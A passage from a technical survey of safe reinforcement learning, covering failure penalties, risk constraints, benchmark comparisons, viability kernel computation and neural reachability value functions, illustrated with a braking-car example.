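The first term in the brackets bounds the reward the car can collect outside the kernel, and the second covers the step on which it leaves. Any penalty above 25 makes the best policy safe, although a smaller one may also work.

The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. If the car could delay the crash for 30 steps instead of 3, the formula would give about 1,000. A lower discount factor also raises the threshold, which is 124 with γ = 0.5 and T = 3. Applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable would remove the delay, but this requires knowing the kernel.

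The penalty needed for safety also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target point, any penalty above zero made the best policy safe. The penalty had to be at least 111 when they rewarded the satellite for being near the target position at any speed, because it could then earn reward in states from which failure was unavoidable.

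The proof depends on deterministic dynamics. Suppose a robot chooses how aggressively to drive, a number a between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of a and crashes with probability a². Under a penalty λ for crashing, its expected score is a − λa², which is highest at a = 1/(2λ) once λ is at least 0.5. With λ = 100, the best choice is a = 0.005, and the robot crashes about once in 40,000 runs. A larger penalty makes crashes rarer, but only a = 0 is safe, and no finite penalty makes that optimal. As a shrinks, the risk falls faster than the reward, so a small enough risk always raises the expected score.

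Randomness does not always cause this problem. On the two routes, any penalty above 20 makes the policy go slowly in every run. More generally, if there are finitely many states and actions, the expected discounted failure cost of unsafe policies that don't choose at random can't fall below some positive minimum, so a large enough penalty outweighs anything they could gain. The problem arises when the policy can reduce the risk smoothly towards zero, as it often can with continuous actions such as steering and braking.

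Smooth dynamics can also break the assumption about time to failure. There may be no upper limit on how long a pole takes to fall when it starts slightly past the point of no return. Massiani and colleagues respond that real systems usually fail faster than such models predict.

The theorem describes an optimal policy, which training a network may not find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for neural networks, because a network's estimates for safe and unsafe states affect each other. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on the penalty: the four-legged robot ignored the safety cost when the penalty was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

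### Policies that choose actions at random

Many algorithms keep the policy random during training so that it explores. They reward its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and weight this reward by a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty theory to these policies, again for deterministic dynamics but with finitely many states and actions.

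An optimal policy with an entropy reward gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it exactly safe. How often it picks one action relative to another depends on the difference in their values divided by the temperature. If an unsafe action has a value 10 lower than a safe one, the policy picks it e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times as often at temperature 1. At temperature 5, the ratio is e⁻², or about 0.14, so a higher temperature needs a larger penalty to keep unsafe actions equally rare.

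Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen δ. A small δ is not enough for a long run, because the chance of at least one unsafe action grows with every step. But they also show that once δ is small enough, the most likely action in each state of the kernel is safe. Engineers can therefore train with the random policy and then deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

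The entropy reward also tends to keep the policy away from danger. A safe policy has fewer actions to choose from near the edge of the kernel, so it can earn less entropy reward there. To test this, Massiani and colleagues trained a policy to lean a pendulum towards an angle of 40° without letting it fall past 90°. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°, so the reward encouraged the policy to enter states from which the pendulum would fall. Policies trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright. They then ran 100 episodes for each temperature, adding random errors to the actions that were absent in training. Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under larger errors.

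A one-legged hopping robot showed the same pattern, but at higher temperatures it moved more slowly, and some policies learned to stand still. The link between entropy and tolerance of errors is experimental, so it does not bound the disturbances that a policy can withstand.

### Limits on the worst runs

An engineer who cares about bad runs can limit them directly with a chance constraint or a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR). A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some threshold. CVaR is the average cost over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 5%.

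Suppose one policy costs 5 in every run, while another costs 0 in 95% of runs and 100 in the rest. Both cost 5 on average. The worst 5% of runs cost 5 under the first policy and 100 under the second, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of 20 on those runs. Only the first also meets a rule that at most 1% of runs may cost more than 10.

These limits add less when every failure is equally bad. If a run has cost 1 when the robot crashes and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. A CVaR limit then acts as a tighter limit on the same probability. For example, if the average cost over the worst 1% of runs must be at most 0.5, the robot may crash in at most 0.5% of runs. On the two routes, the best policy goes fast in 1 of every 100 runs and crashes in about 5 of every 1,000 runs.

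Estimating the tail is also difficult. If an update uses 100 runs, the worst 1% is a single run. *TRC* (2023) adds a CVaR limit to a trust-region method like CPO. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct estimates of rare costs are unstable during training because the policy keeps changing and the costs within a run are correlated.

Their method computes an upper bound on the current policy's risk without estimating the tail directly. The engineer first describes an acceptable distribution of costs, including the share of runs that may reach the limit. The algorithm then measures how far the observed costs are from this reference and converts the difference into the bound. While the bound is within a set budget, training improves the reward. If it exceeds the budget, training only reduces cost until the bound is acceptable again.

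Chemingui and colleagues report fewer and less severe violations during training than with methods that limit the average cost or model the tail of its distribution. They also prove that each sufficiently small update keeps the risk within the budget with high probability. The result depends on the reference the engineer chooses, and the budget is above zero, so the policy may still fail in some runs.

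### Recent benchmark results

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every method ten times for 500 million steps and tested each final policy on 128 episodes. They call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The table shows the results across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

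| Method | How it handles cost | Average cost below 25 | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 of 24 | 2 |
| PPO with cost penalty | Subtracts cost from the reward | 12 of 24 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a multiplier | 23 of 24 | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | Learns a multiplier with a PID update | 19 of 24 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 of 24 | 1 |
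| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 of 24 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost within a trust region | 20 of 24 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 of 24 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often but rarely earned the highest reward. P3O and FOCOPS earned more but went over the limit more often. The ranking depends on tuning. On one task, changing a single PPO setting raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. When the policies used camera images, the methods earned less and did not reliably meet the limit. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods learned anything useful from images.

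None of these figures shows how many episodes stayed within the limit. An average cost of 24 over 128 episodes counts as safe even if one episode had a cost of 3,072 and the rest had zero.

The tasks also don't test whether a policy satisfies an invariant. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the designers of Safety Gymnasium built it around limits on total expected cost. In tasks that assign a cost of 1 to each step over a speed limit, a policy that speeds for 20 steps in every episode counts as safe if the cost limit is 20 or more.

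### Where an average is the right target

A limit on average cost suits harm that adds up across runs and has no threshold beyond which it becomes much worse, such as wear on a fleet of robots. Suppose the runs are independent and each causes 5 units of wear on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Over 1,000 runs, the total is about 5,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 95. The operator pays for the total, so runs with less wear can offset a run with 10 units. An invariant that capped every run at 5 units would reduce reward for no benefit.

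Electricity bills and routine maintenance work the same way. For a machine that runs for years, the long-run average usually fits better than the discounted sum, which would let a policy save energy in the first hour and waste it afterwards.

The same quantity can need both an average limit and an invariant. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car whose energy use must not exceed what is in the battery before it reaches a charging station. An average limit controls what the owner spends on electricity over a year. It doesn't stop the car from running out on a particular trip, because using less energy yesterday doesn't help if the battery is flat today. Preventing that requires an invariant on the remaining charge, like the earlier one on fuel in a tank.

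## Computing the states from which failure can be avoided

A policy can keep an invariant only from states in the viability kernel. An engineer who knows where the kernel ends can forbid actions that would take the system outside it, instead of relying on a cost or penalty to teach the policy to avoid them. For a small system with a known model, a simple algorithm computes the kernel. For larger systems, the computation requires special structure or an approximation learned from data.

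*The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) traces the viability kernel to a 1985 meeting, where the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced it with economic and biological applications in mind. Control theorists call a "viability domain" in Aubin's theory a controlled invariant set (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990, *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*).

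### Removing states pass by pass

The algorithm starts with R₀, the set of all states outside the failure set. Each pass then removes the states from which every action leads out of the current set:

Rₙ₊₁ = { s in Rₙ : f(s, a) is in Rₙ for at least one action a }.

From any state in Rₙ, some sequence of actions avoids failure for at least n steps. The algorithm stops when a pass removes no states. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, credit this procedure to Aubin as well.

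For the car and the wall, the smallest distance needed at each speed describes the remaining set.

| After pass | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

After one pass, a car at speed 4 needs 3 units, because it still moves 3 units when it brakes. After two passes it needs 5, since braking brings it to speed 3, which needs another 2 units according to the first pass. After three passes it needs 6. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the kernel consists of the states with

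d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

A state removed in pass n leads to a crash n steps later under full braking. For example, the second pass removes the state d = 2, v = 3, and a car braking fully from there goes through the wall on its second step.

A supervisor that uses the kernel only has to check one step ahead. In the earlier example, the supervisor accelerated at d = 4 and v = 3. From that state, both accelerating and holding the speed lead out of the kernel, so the car has to brake.

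The final set is the largest controlled invariant set outside the failure set. It is controlled invariant because every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state. It is the largest because it contains every other controlled invariant set C outside the failure set. Every state in C has an action that leads back into C. R₀ contains C, and if Rₙ contains C, those actions also lead into Rₙ, so the next pass removes no state of C. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for systems with disturbances, where a state remains only if a single action leads to remaining states under every allowed disturbance.

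### When the passes converge

If there are finitely many states, the algorithm always stops, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. With infinitely many states, it may run forever. For example, if the car's brakes can slip at every step and the road has no end, the distance needed at speed 1 rises by 1 with each pass. Only the states in which the car is at rest are never removed, which is the correct answer.

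The surviving states do not always form the kernel, though. Suppose a state has infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n leads to failure after n steps. The state survives every pass because some action delays failure for long enough, but every action eventually leads to failure. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the passes converge to the kernel if the set of states outside the failure set is closed (it includes its own boundary), the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. The infinite list of actions is unbounded, but steering and braking with physical limits meet the condition on actions.

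In continuous time there is no next step to check, so the algorithm looks for boundary points at which every possible direction of motion leads out of the set. Frankowska and Quincampoix observe that removing only these points from a solid region changes nothing, because the algorithm then closes the set, which restores them. They instead remove a small ball around each point, with a radius calculated from the dynamics so that the ball cannot touch the kernel, and prove that this version converges.

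### The cost of a grid

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the usual method divides the state space into a grid. With 50 points per dimension, 3 dimensions need 125,000 cells, 6 need about 16 billion and 10 need about 10¹⁷. Storing one bit per cell takes about 2 gigabytes in 6 dimensions and 12 million gigabytes in 10. Each pass must also try the available actions in every remaining cell. In 1995, Aubin and Frankowska reported that the algorithms ran on personal computers "for small dimensions". Faster hardware has since helped only a little, because each new dimension multiplies the work by 50.

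A grid also introduces errors, because the next state usually falls between grid points. Suppose the car's grid contains only even distances. Rounding each new distance up to the nearest grid point gives a required distance of 4 units at speed 4. The car needs 6, so the computed kernel includes states from which a crash is certain. Rounding down gives 8 units, which is safe but excludes a state that belongs to the kernel.

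Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre enlarge the set of possible next states until it contains a grid point, and prove that the computed kernel converges to the true one as the grid and the time step become finer. But at any fixed resolution, the computed kernel may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that it may classify unsafe states as safe.

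Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this problem for systems whose model includes a neural network. They divide the state space into boxes and calculate bounds on where each box can move under a given action. A box counts as safe only if a single action takes the whole box into the safe boxes. The algorithm sorts the boxes into a set that is certainly controlled invariant, a set that certainly lies outside the kernel, and an undecided set. Splitting boxes shrinks the undecided set.

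Ye and colleagues need to test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible actions. Their bounds are linear in the action, so flat boundaries divide the action space into regions in which all actions give the same test result, and testing one action per region is enough. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Structure that reduces the cost

If a system splits into parts with separate controls, dynamics and safety rules, an engineer can compute a kernel for each part. For a 6-dimensional system made of two 3-dimensional ones, this takes two grids of 125,000 cells each instead of one with 16 billion. For linear dynamics, algorithms can describe the remaining states by flat-sided shapes, without using a grid.

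Other systems are monotone, meaning their states have an order from better to worse and the dynamics preserve it. For the car, being closer to the wall or moving faster is always worse. If two cars take the same action, the one that started in the worse state never ends up in the better one. So at each speed, all distances above some threshold are safe, and the algorithm can store that threshold instead of a column of cells.

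Sonmez and colleagues use this to speed up each pass. A binary search finds the new threshold in each column, so a column of 1,000 cells needs about 10 checks, and the computer can process all the columns at once. In three dimensions, their method handles a grid of 10⁹ cells in under 50 milliseconds and one of 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. That is fast enough to recompute the kernel while the system runs, for example when the road surface changes. Their test problems include adaptive cruise control, where the state is the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars.

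However, storing thresholds removes only one dimension from the grid, so a 10-dimensional system with 50 points per dimension still needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ thresholds. Many systems are also not monotone. For example, when a car steers around an obstacle, moving left helps on one side of the obstacle and hurts on the other.

### Random dynamics

When the next state is random, the algorithm can keep the states from which some action leads to a remaining state with probability one. The result is the set of states from which a policy can avoid failure with probability one, but on the icy road this set contains only the states in which the car is at rest.

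A probabilistic controlled invariant set asks for less. For a horizon N and a tolerance ε, it is a set of safe states from each of which some policy stays in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. To compute one, the algorithm works backwards from step N. It sets p_N(s) to 1 for states in the current set and 0 elsewhere, and then calculates

pⱼ(s) = max over a of E[pⱼ₊₁(s′)]

for each state s in the set, where s′ is the random next state. It removes the states for which p₀(s) is below 1 − ε, and repeats the calculation with the smaller set until no state drops out.

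Repeating the pass can remove many states that survive the first one. Suppose braking fails 1 time in 10, N is 2 and ε is 0.05. At d = 0 and v = 1, the car avoids a crash with probability 0.9, so the first pass removes this state. At d = 1 and v = 1, it avoids a crash for two steps with probability 0.99, so this state remains. In the second pass, however, a single braking failure at d = 1 takes the car out of the set, so its probability of staying falls to 0.9 and the pass removes this state too. Later passes remove the moving states at d = 2, d = 3 and so on, until only cars at rest remain.

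With N = 1 and ε = 0.1, the set is the same as the kernel for a dry road. But the guarantee is weak, because a car at d = 6 and v = 4 has to brake successfully four times in a row, which happens in only 66% of runs.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute such sets without knowing the transition probabilities. It assumes a linear MDP, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The expected values in the backward calculation are then weighted sums of the same features, so least-squares regression can estimate them from recorded transitions. At each step, the method subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which is larger where there is less data. With a chosen confidence η, the method doesn't overestimate any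 of the safety probabilities.

That guarantee applies to a set chosen before seeing the data. The search for an invariant set uses the data to choose the set, so it may select one that looks safe because of a chance error. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore check the finished set on a second, independent dataset. The chance that this check accepts a set that is not invariant in the required sense is at most 1 − η.

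One test of the method used a version of MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The computed set served as a safety filter during training. With the reinforcement learning algorithm DQN, the filter raised the number of training runs without an unsafe step from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, SARSA, the filter also raised the number of safe runs from 9 to 30, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

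With no failures in 30 runs, the true share of unsafe runs could still be almost 10%. The guarantee also assumes a linear MDP, but the car in the test moves deterministically and has infinitely many possible next states, so no finite list of features can represent its motion as one. The method needs a small safe set to start from and a finite list of actions. For continuous states it also needs a grid, which limits it to a few dimensions.

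### Learning the kernel from recorded data

Without a model of the system, an algorithm has to find the kernel from recorded states and actions. Finding the whole kernel takes many samples, and a particular policy may not need all of it. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) consider a constraint that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest allowed one. They show that the constraint has to allow the nearest safe action and forbid any unsafe action that is as near or nearer. If the policy already brakes at d = 4 and v = 3, the constraint can wrongly allow acceleration there without causing a crash. A different policy might propose accelerating there, and the constraint would then have to forbid it.

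Wang and Zhang propose Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), which is designed to learn as much of the kernel as a fixed dataset supports. It imitates the classical algorithm by using one neural network classifier for each pass, which estimates whether a state remains after that pass.

To train the network for pass k, the method labels each recorded transition 1 if it caused no violation and led to a state that remained after pass k − 1, and 0 otherwise. The two labels stay equally far apart however many passes there are, but discounted reachability values can shrink towards zero over long horizons, so small network errors can change their sign.

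The classical algorithm checks whether any action leads to a remaining state, but a dataset contains only the actions taken. MoViL therefore estimates the probability that an action in the recorded behaviour gets the label 1. If this probability is above zero, a suitable action exists. In practice, MoViL keeps a state if the estimate is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1.

The method takes two further steps to avoid removing states wrongly, because a removed state never returns and its absence can cause the removal of states that lead to it. First, since positive labels can be rare, the training loss gives an error on a positive label 199 times the weight of an error on a negative one. A calibration step then corrects the inflated estimates so that the threshold keeps its meaning. Second, the method keeps any recorded state that was followed by at least k safe steps in the data,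 whatever the network predicts. The passes end when the share of held-out states that remain stops changing.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Wang and Zhang prove that the learned sets can recover part of the kernel when transitions are deterministic. Let C be a set of safe states in which the recorded behaviour always has at least probability α of taking a safe step that stays in C. In every pass, the network's estimate may be too low by at most ε₋ and too high by at most ε₊. If

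ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

every learned set contains C, and the set for pass k contains no state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable. In the limit, the learned set contains C and lies inside the kernel.

For example, let p_min be 0.1, α be 0.2 and both errors be at most 0.09. A state with no suitable action has a true probability of 0, so its estimate is at most 0.09 and the method removes it. A state in C has an estimate of at least 0.11, so it remains.

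The error bounds must hold at every state the previous pass kept, including states the dataset hardly covers, and training a network on samples does not guarantee this. The condition on α is also hardest to meet at the edge of the kernel, where perhaps only full braking or full steering is safe. If the recorded driver chose actions evenly from a continuous range, the probability of that one action is zero, so the theorem does not cover the edge.

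### A comparison with a known kernel

Wang and Zhang measured the errors on a system small enough for a grid. The system was a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, so its state is two position coordinates and a heading. The car has to avoid a round obstacle. MoViL learned from 200,000 recorded transitions. Some of these had the steering at its limits, so those extreme actions had a positive probability. Wang and Zhang compared the result with a reference computed on a grid of about 331,000 points.

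The table gives averages over three training runs. Overlap is the number of states that both the method and the reference classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them classifies as safe. False positives are unsafe states that the method classifies as safe, as a share of all unsafe states.

| Method | Overlap | False positives | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
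| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI, which uses the known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR, which learns discounted values from data | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL needs no model and comes close to the reference after 20 to 23 passes. But overlap counts both kinds of error equally. For an invariant, accepting an unsafe state is worse than rejecting a safe one, because it can cause a crash rather than just reduce reward. FISOR had the lowest rate of these false positives and MoViL the highest. A rate of 0.42% can still understate the risk, because a policy that seeks reward near the edge of the kernel may visit the misclassified states more often than the test sample did.

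### Seventeen tasks and an unchecked fallback

Wang and Zhang then applied MoViL to 17 tasks from an offline benchmark, without a reference kernel. In eight of them, a simulated ball, car, drone or four-legged robot moves down a corridor or around a circle. The other nine are driving tasks with different roads and traffic densities.

In these tasks, one network proposes actions by imitating recorded runs with high reward and low cost. Two other networks each estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to a remaining state, and the action passes if both estimates are at least 0.99. Otherwise, a fallback compares the proposal with nine random variations of it and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

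MoViL's average cost was below the limit of 10 on all 17 tasks. One of the six other methods, GSCO, also stayed below the limit on every task, but with lower average reward and higher average cost. MoViL's average cost per episode was about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. On at least 12 of the 17 tasks its cost was above zero, so some episodes violated the safety condition, and the policies did not reach the expected cost of zero that Wang and Zhang state as their training objective.

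The viability estimates contributed to the low cost. On the robot tasks, the imitation policy alone earned more reward than the full method, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost gave less reward and more cost than the full method. Removing the calibration raised the cost, and removing the protection for states with recorded safe continuations raised it further.

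The fallback does not guarantee safety, even if the learned set is exactly right. When a proposed action fails the safety check, the fallback chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost without applying the check to the alternatives. It can even execute the action that was just rejected. The cost prediction assumes that the system follows the recorded behaviour after that action, so it does not show whether the system can still avoid failure.

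All ten candidates may also be unsafe. If only full braking keeps a car in the kernel and the policy proposes to accelerate, nine small variations on accelerating are unlikely to include full braking. In a deterministic system, every state in the true kernel has at least one action that keeps the system there, but the fallback does not search for such an action.

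## Learning a reachability value function with a neural network

A neural network can learn a reachability value function from simulated steps, without a grid, for systems with dozens of dimensions. But the equation that defines the value has many wrong solutions, and the usual remedy, discounting the future, can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable.

### The worst moment of a trajectory

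Let V(s) be the smallest margin along the trajectory from state s under the best possible actions. If the worst moment is now, that margin is g(s), and no action can change it. If the worst moment is still to come, it is the smallest margin from the next state onwards, which the policy makes as large as it can. V(s) is the smaller of the two:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a similar recursion, called a Bellman equation, but it adds the current step's reward to the next state's value. Good steps can therefore make up for bad ones, which is impossible when the recursion takes a minimum instead.

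In the example of the car and the wall, stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 units, so V = d − v(v − 1)/2, provided the simulator lets the car continue past the wall. At d = 2 and v = 3, the value is −1. Braking leads to a state with value −1, holding the speed leads to one with value −4, and accelerating leads to one with value −8. The recursion takes the smaller of the best of these values, −1, and the current margin, 2, so it also gives −1.

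### The game against a disturbance

If a disturbance w also affects the next state, the policy has to prepare for the worst one:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

This describes a game in which the policy maximizes the smallest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. The disturbance moves second, so it can react to the action. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. If V(s) is positive, then for every such strategy some choice of actions keeps the margin positive, whereas a negative V(s) means that at least one strategy makes the margin negative at some point, whatever actions the policy takes.

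If the car's brakes can slip once per run, the state d = 3, v = 3 has a value of 0 if they have already slipped and −3 if they haven't, because in the worst case they slip immediately and the car travels 3 units further.

Control theorists often write the same game in continuous time. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, give the equation for a horizon that ends at time T:

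0 = min{ g(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) }, with V(s, T) = g(s).

Here f is the state's rate of change and ∇V lists the slope of V along each state dimension, so the second term is the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory. The first term is zero when the worst moment is now. If the worst moment lies ahead, the value stays constant until the system gets there, so the second term is zero. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality.

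V can have kinks where its slope is undefined, for example where passing an obstacle on the left becomes better than passing it on the right. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, and Hirsch and colleagues prove that V is the only continuous viscosity solution. Grid solvers compute V backwards from time T.

### Why plain iteration fails

To train a network, an engineer might start from a guess for V, apply the right-hand side of the recursion at many states, fit the network to the results and repeat. With an infinite horizon, this procedure can converge to the wrong V. If the safety margin g(s) is never below −10, then V = −50 everywhere satisfies the recursion, because the smaller of g(s) and −50 is always −50, and the same holds for any other constant below −10. A network that outputs −50 for every state therefore has zero training error while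 classifying every state as unsafe.

An exact table avoids this problem if it starts from V = g. After n passes, it holds the best achievable worst margin over n steps, and its non-negative entries are the states that remain after n passes of the kernel algorithm. But a network introduces errors at every fit, and the recursion may never correct an estimate that is too low. Suppose the network assigns the value 5 to the car at rest at d = 10, where the true value is 10, and is right everywhere else. Standing still leads back to the same wrong value, and driving off at speed 1 leads to a state with value 9. The next pass raises the estimate to 9, and no later pass changes it.

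The recursion is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor at every pass, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated passes converge to it from any starting point. According to *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the recursion is unsuitable as a direct learning target because it lacks this property.

### Discounting as a random stop

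In 2019, Jaime Fisac and co-authors proposed a discounted version that is a contraction:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Chen and colleagues explain γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it stops at the current step and only the current margin counts. The gap between any two estimates of the value function shrinks by a factor of γ with each pass. Reducing an initial error tenfold therefore takes 22 passes with γ = 0.9 and about 230 with γ = 0.99.

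Mixing in the present margin biases the estimate towards optimism, because the margin is never smaller than the true value and so can only raise the result. Every state in the kernel still counts as safe, but some states from which failure is unavoidable may count as safe too.

The car shows how this happens. Just after the crash, at d = −1 and v = 1, the discounted value is −1. One step earlier, at d = 0 and v = 2, it is −γ. At d = 2 and v = 3, it is

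2(1 − γ) − γ².

With γ = 0.9 this is −0.61, which has the right sign. With γ = 0.7 it is +0.11, so a car that is certain to crash counts as safe. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.73, and states further from the crash need a larger γ. At d = 5 and v = 4, one step further back, the value is only −0.05 even with γ = 0.9, and a small network error could turn it positive.

The formula above gives an optimistic approximation of the kernel, although Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Fisac's method as learning a conservative one.

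The bias disappears as γ approaches 1. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves this for the value of every fixed policy, but the result does not specify how large γ must be for a particular system. Engineers usually raise γ during training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 for the discounted baseline. But a larger γ amplifies network errors. If each fit is off by at most δ, the final error can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ for γ = 0.9 and 100δ for γ = 0.99.

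### Discounts that keep the sign

Another way to discount is to multiply the future value by γ without mixing in the present margin:

V(s) = min{ g(s), γ · max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The margin at step t is now multiplied by γᵗ. Since γᵗ is positive, a trajectory has a negative discounted margin exactly when it has a negative margin. Li and colleagues prove that a recursion of this type, with a worst-case disturbance, is a contraction and gives the correct set of states for every γ below 1. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove the corresponding continuous-time result for reaching a target and note that the argument for avoiding failure is analogous.

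The table compares the two discounts for three states of the car.

| State | True value | Fisac, γ = 0.9 | Fisac, γ = 0.7 | Sign-preserving, γ = 0.9 | Sign-preserving, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest, d = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 3, v = 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 2, v = 3 | −1 | −0.61 | 0.11 | −0.81 | −0.49 |

The sign-preserving discount classifies all three states correctly, but it gives the same value, 0, to a parked car 10 units from the wall and to a car that will only just stop in time. Li and colleagues showed that when the only task is to avoid failure, the value is 0 on the whole kernel and negative everywhere else. The discounted margins of a safe trajectory shrink towards zero, however large the original margins are.

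A network can't output exactly 0 on the whole kernel, so the engineer has to accept states with values slightly below 0. If the cut-off is −0.01 and γ is 0.9, this test can wrongly accept a state from which the car will go 1 unit through the wall 44 or more steps later, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just below 0.01. Removing the formula's bias therefore helps only if the network is extremely accurate.

Li and colleagues also analyse a cautious version that subtracts a small amount λ at every pass. This makes the learned value lower than the exact one by at least λ and at most λ/(1 − γ). The subtraction helps if the policy also has a target to reach, because states from which it can reach the target safely have positive values. For avoidance alone, no exact value is above 0, so after the subtraction every state in the kernel counts as unsafe.

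*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores positive values by rewarding arrival in a set already known to be safe. If the system arrives after τ steps without failing first, the run is worth β^τ, for some β below 1. Otherwise it is worth 0. When the car's known safe set is standing still in front of the wall, a car at d = 3 and v = 3 reaches it in three steps, so with β = 0.9 its value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A car at d = 2 and v = 3 can't reach it, so its value is 0. In a random system, a positive value means only that safe arrival is possible. On the icy road, for example, a car touching the wall at speed 1 has a value of 0.81 but a 1 in 10 chance of crashing.

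Choi and colleagues use a weight that grows with time instead of shrinking. This preserves both the sign and the margin, so the parked car's value stays at 10. But a growing weight enlarges the difference between two guesses, so this recursion is not a contraction either. They therefore compute the function backwards from a final time.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested their shrinking weight on a two-dimensional system and a three-dimensional Dubins car. They assumed known dynamics and compared the learned functions with numerical solutions. The plots show small differences, and the learned boundary between safe and unsafe states closely follows the numerical one. El-Hajj and colleagues do not establish whether training always converges, since fitting a network after each pass can destroy the contraction.

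### Contraction without a discount

Chen and colleagues use separate parameters to control the accuracy of the value and the stability of training. Their method draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), and takes the smallest margin over those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the network's estimate for the state where the steps end. Otherwise, it ignores everything after that state. Training is a contraction for any δ below 1, and the value becomes exact as λ approaches 1.

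When λ is below 1, the result is optimistic because it leaves out part of the future, as in Fisac's version. The value also describes one given policy rather than the best possible one, so a negative value may mean only that this policy would fail.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 37 joints, on flat ground, on rough terrain and among moving obstacles. With λ = 0.99, the average lookahead is 100 steps. They report that the method learned more accurate boundaries and margins than one-step discounted learning did. They don't prove an error bound for the trained network, and when labeling safety, they assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe.

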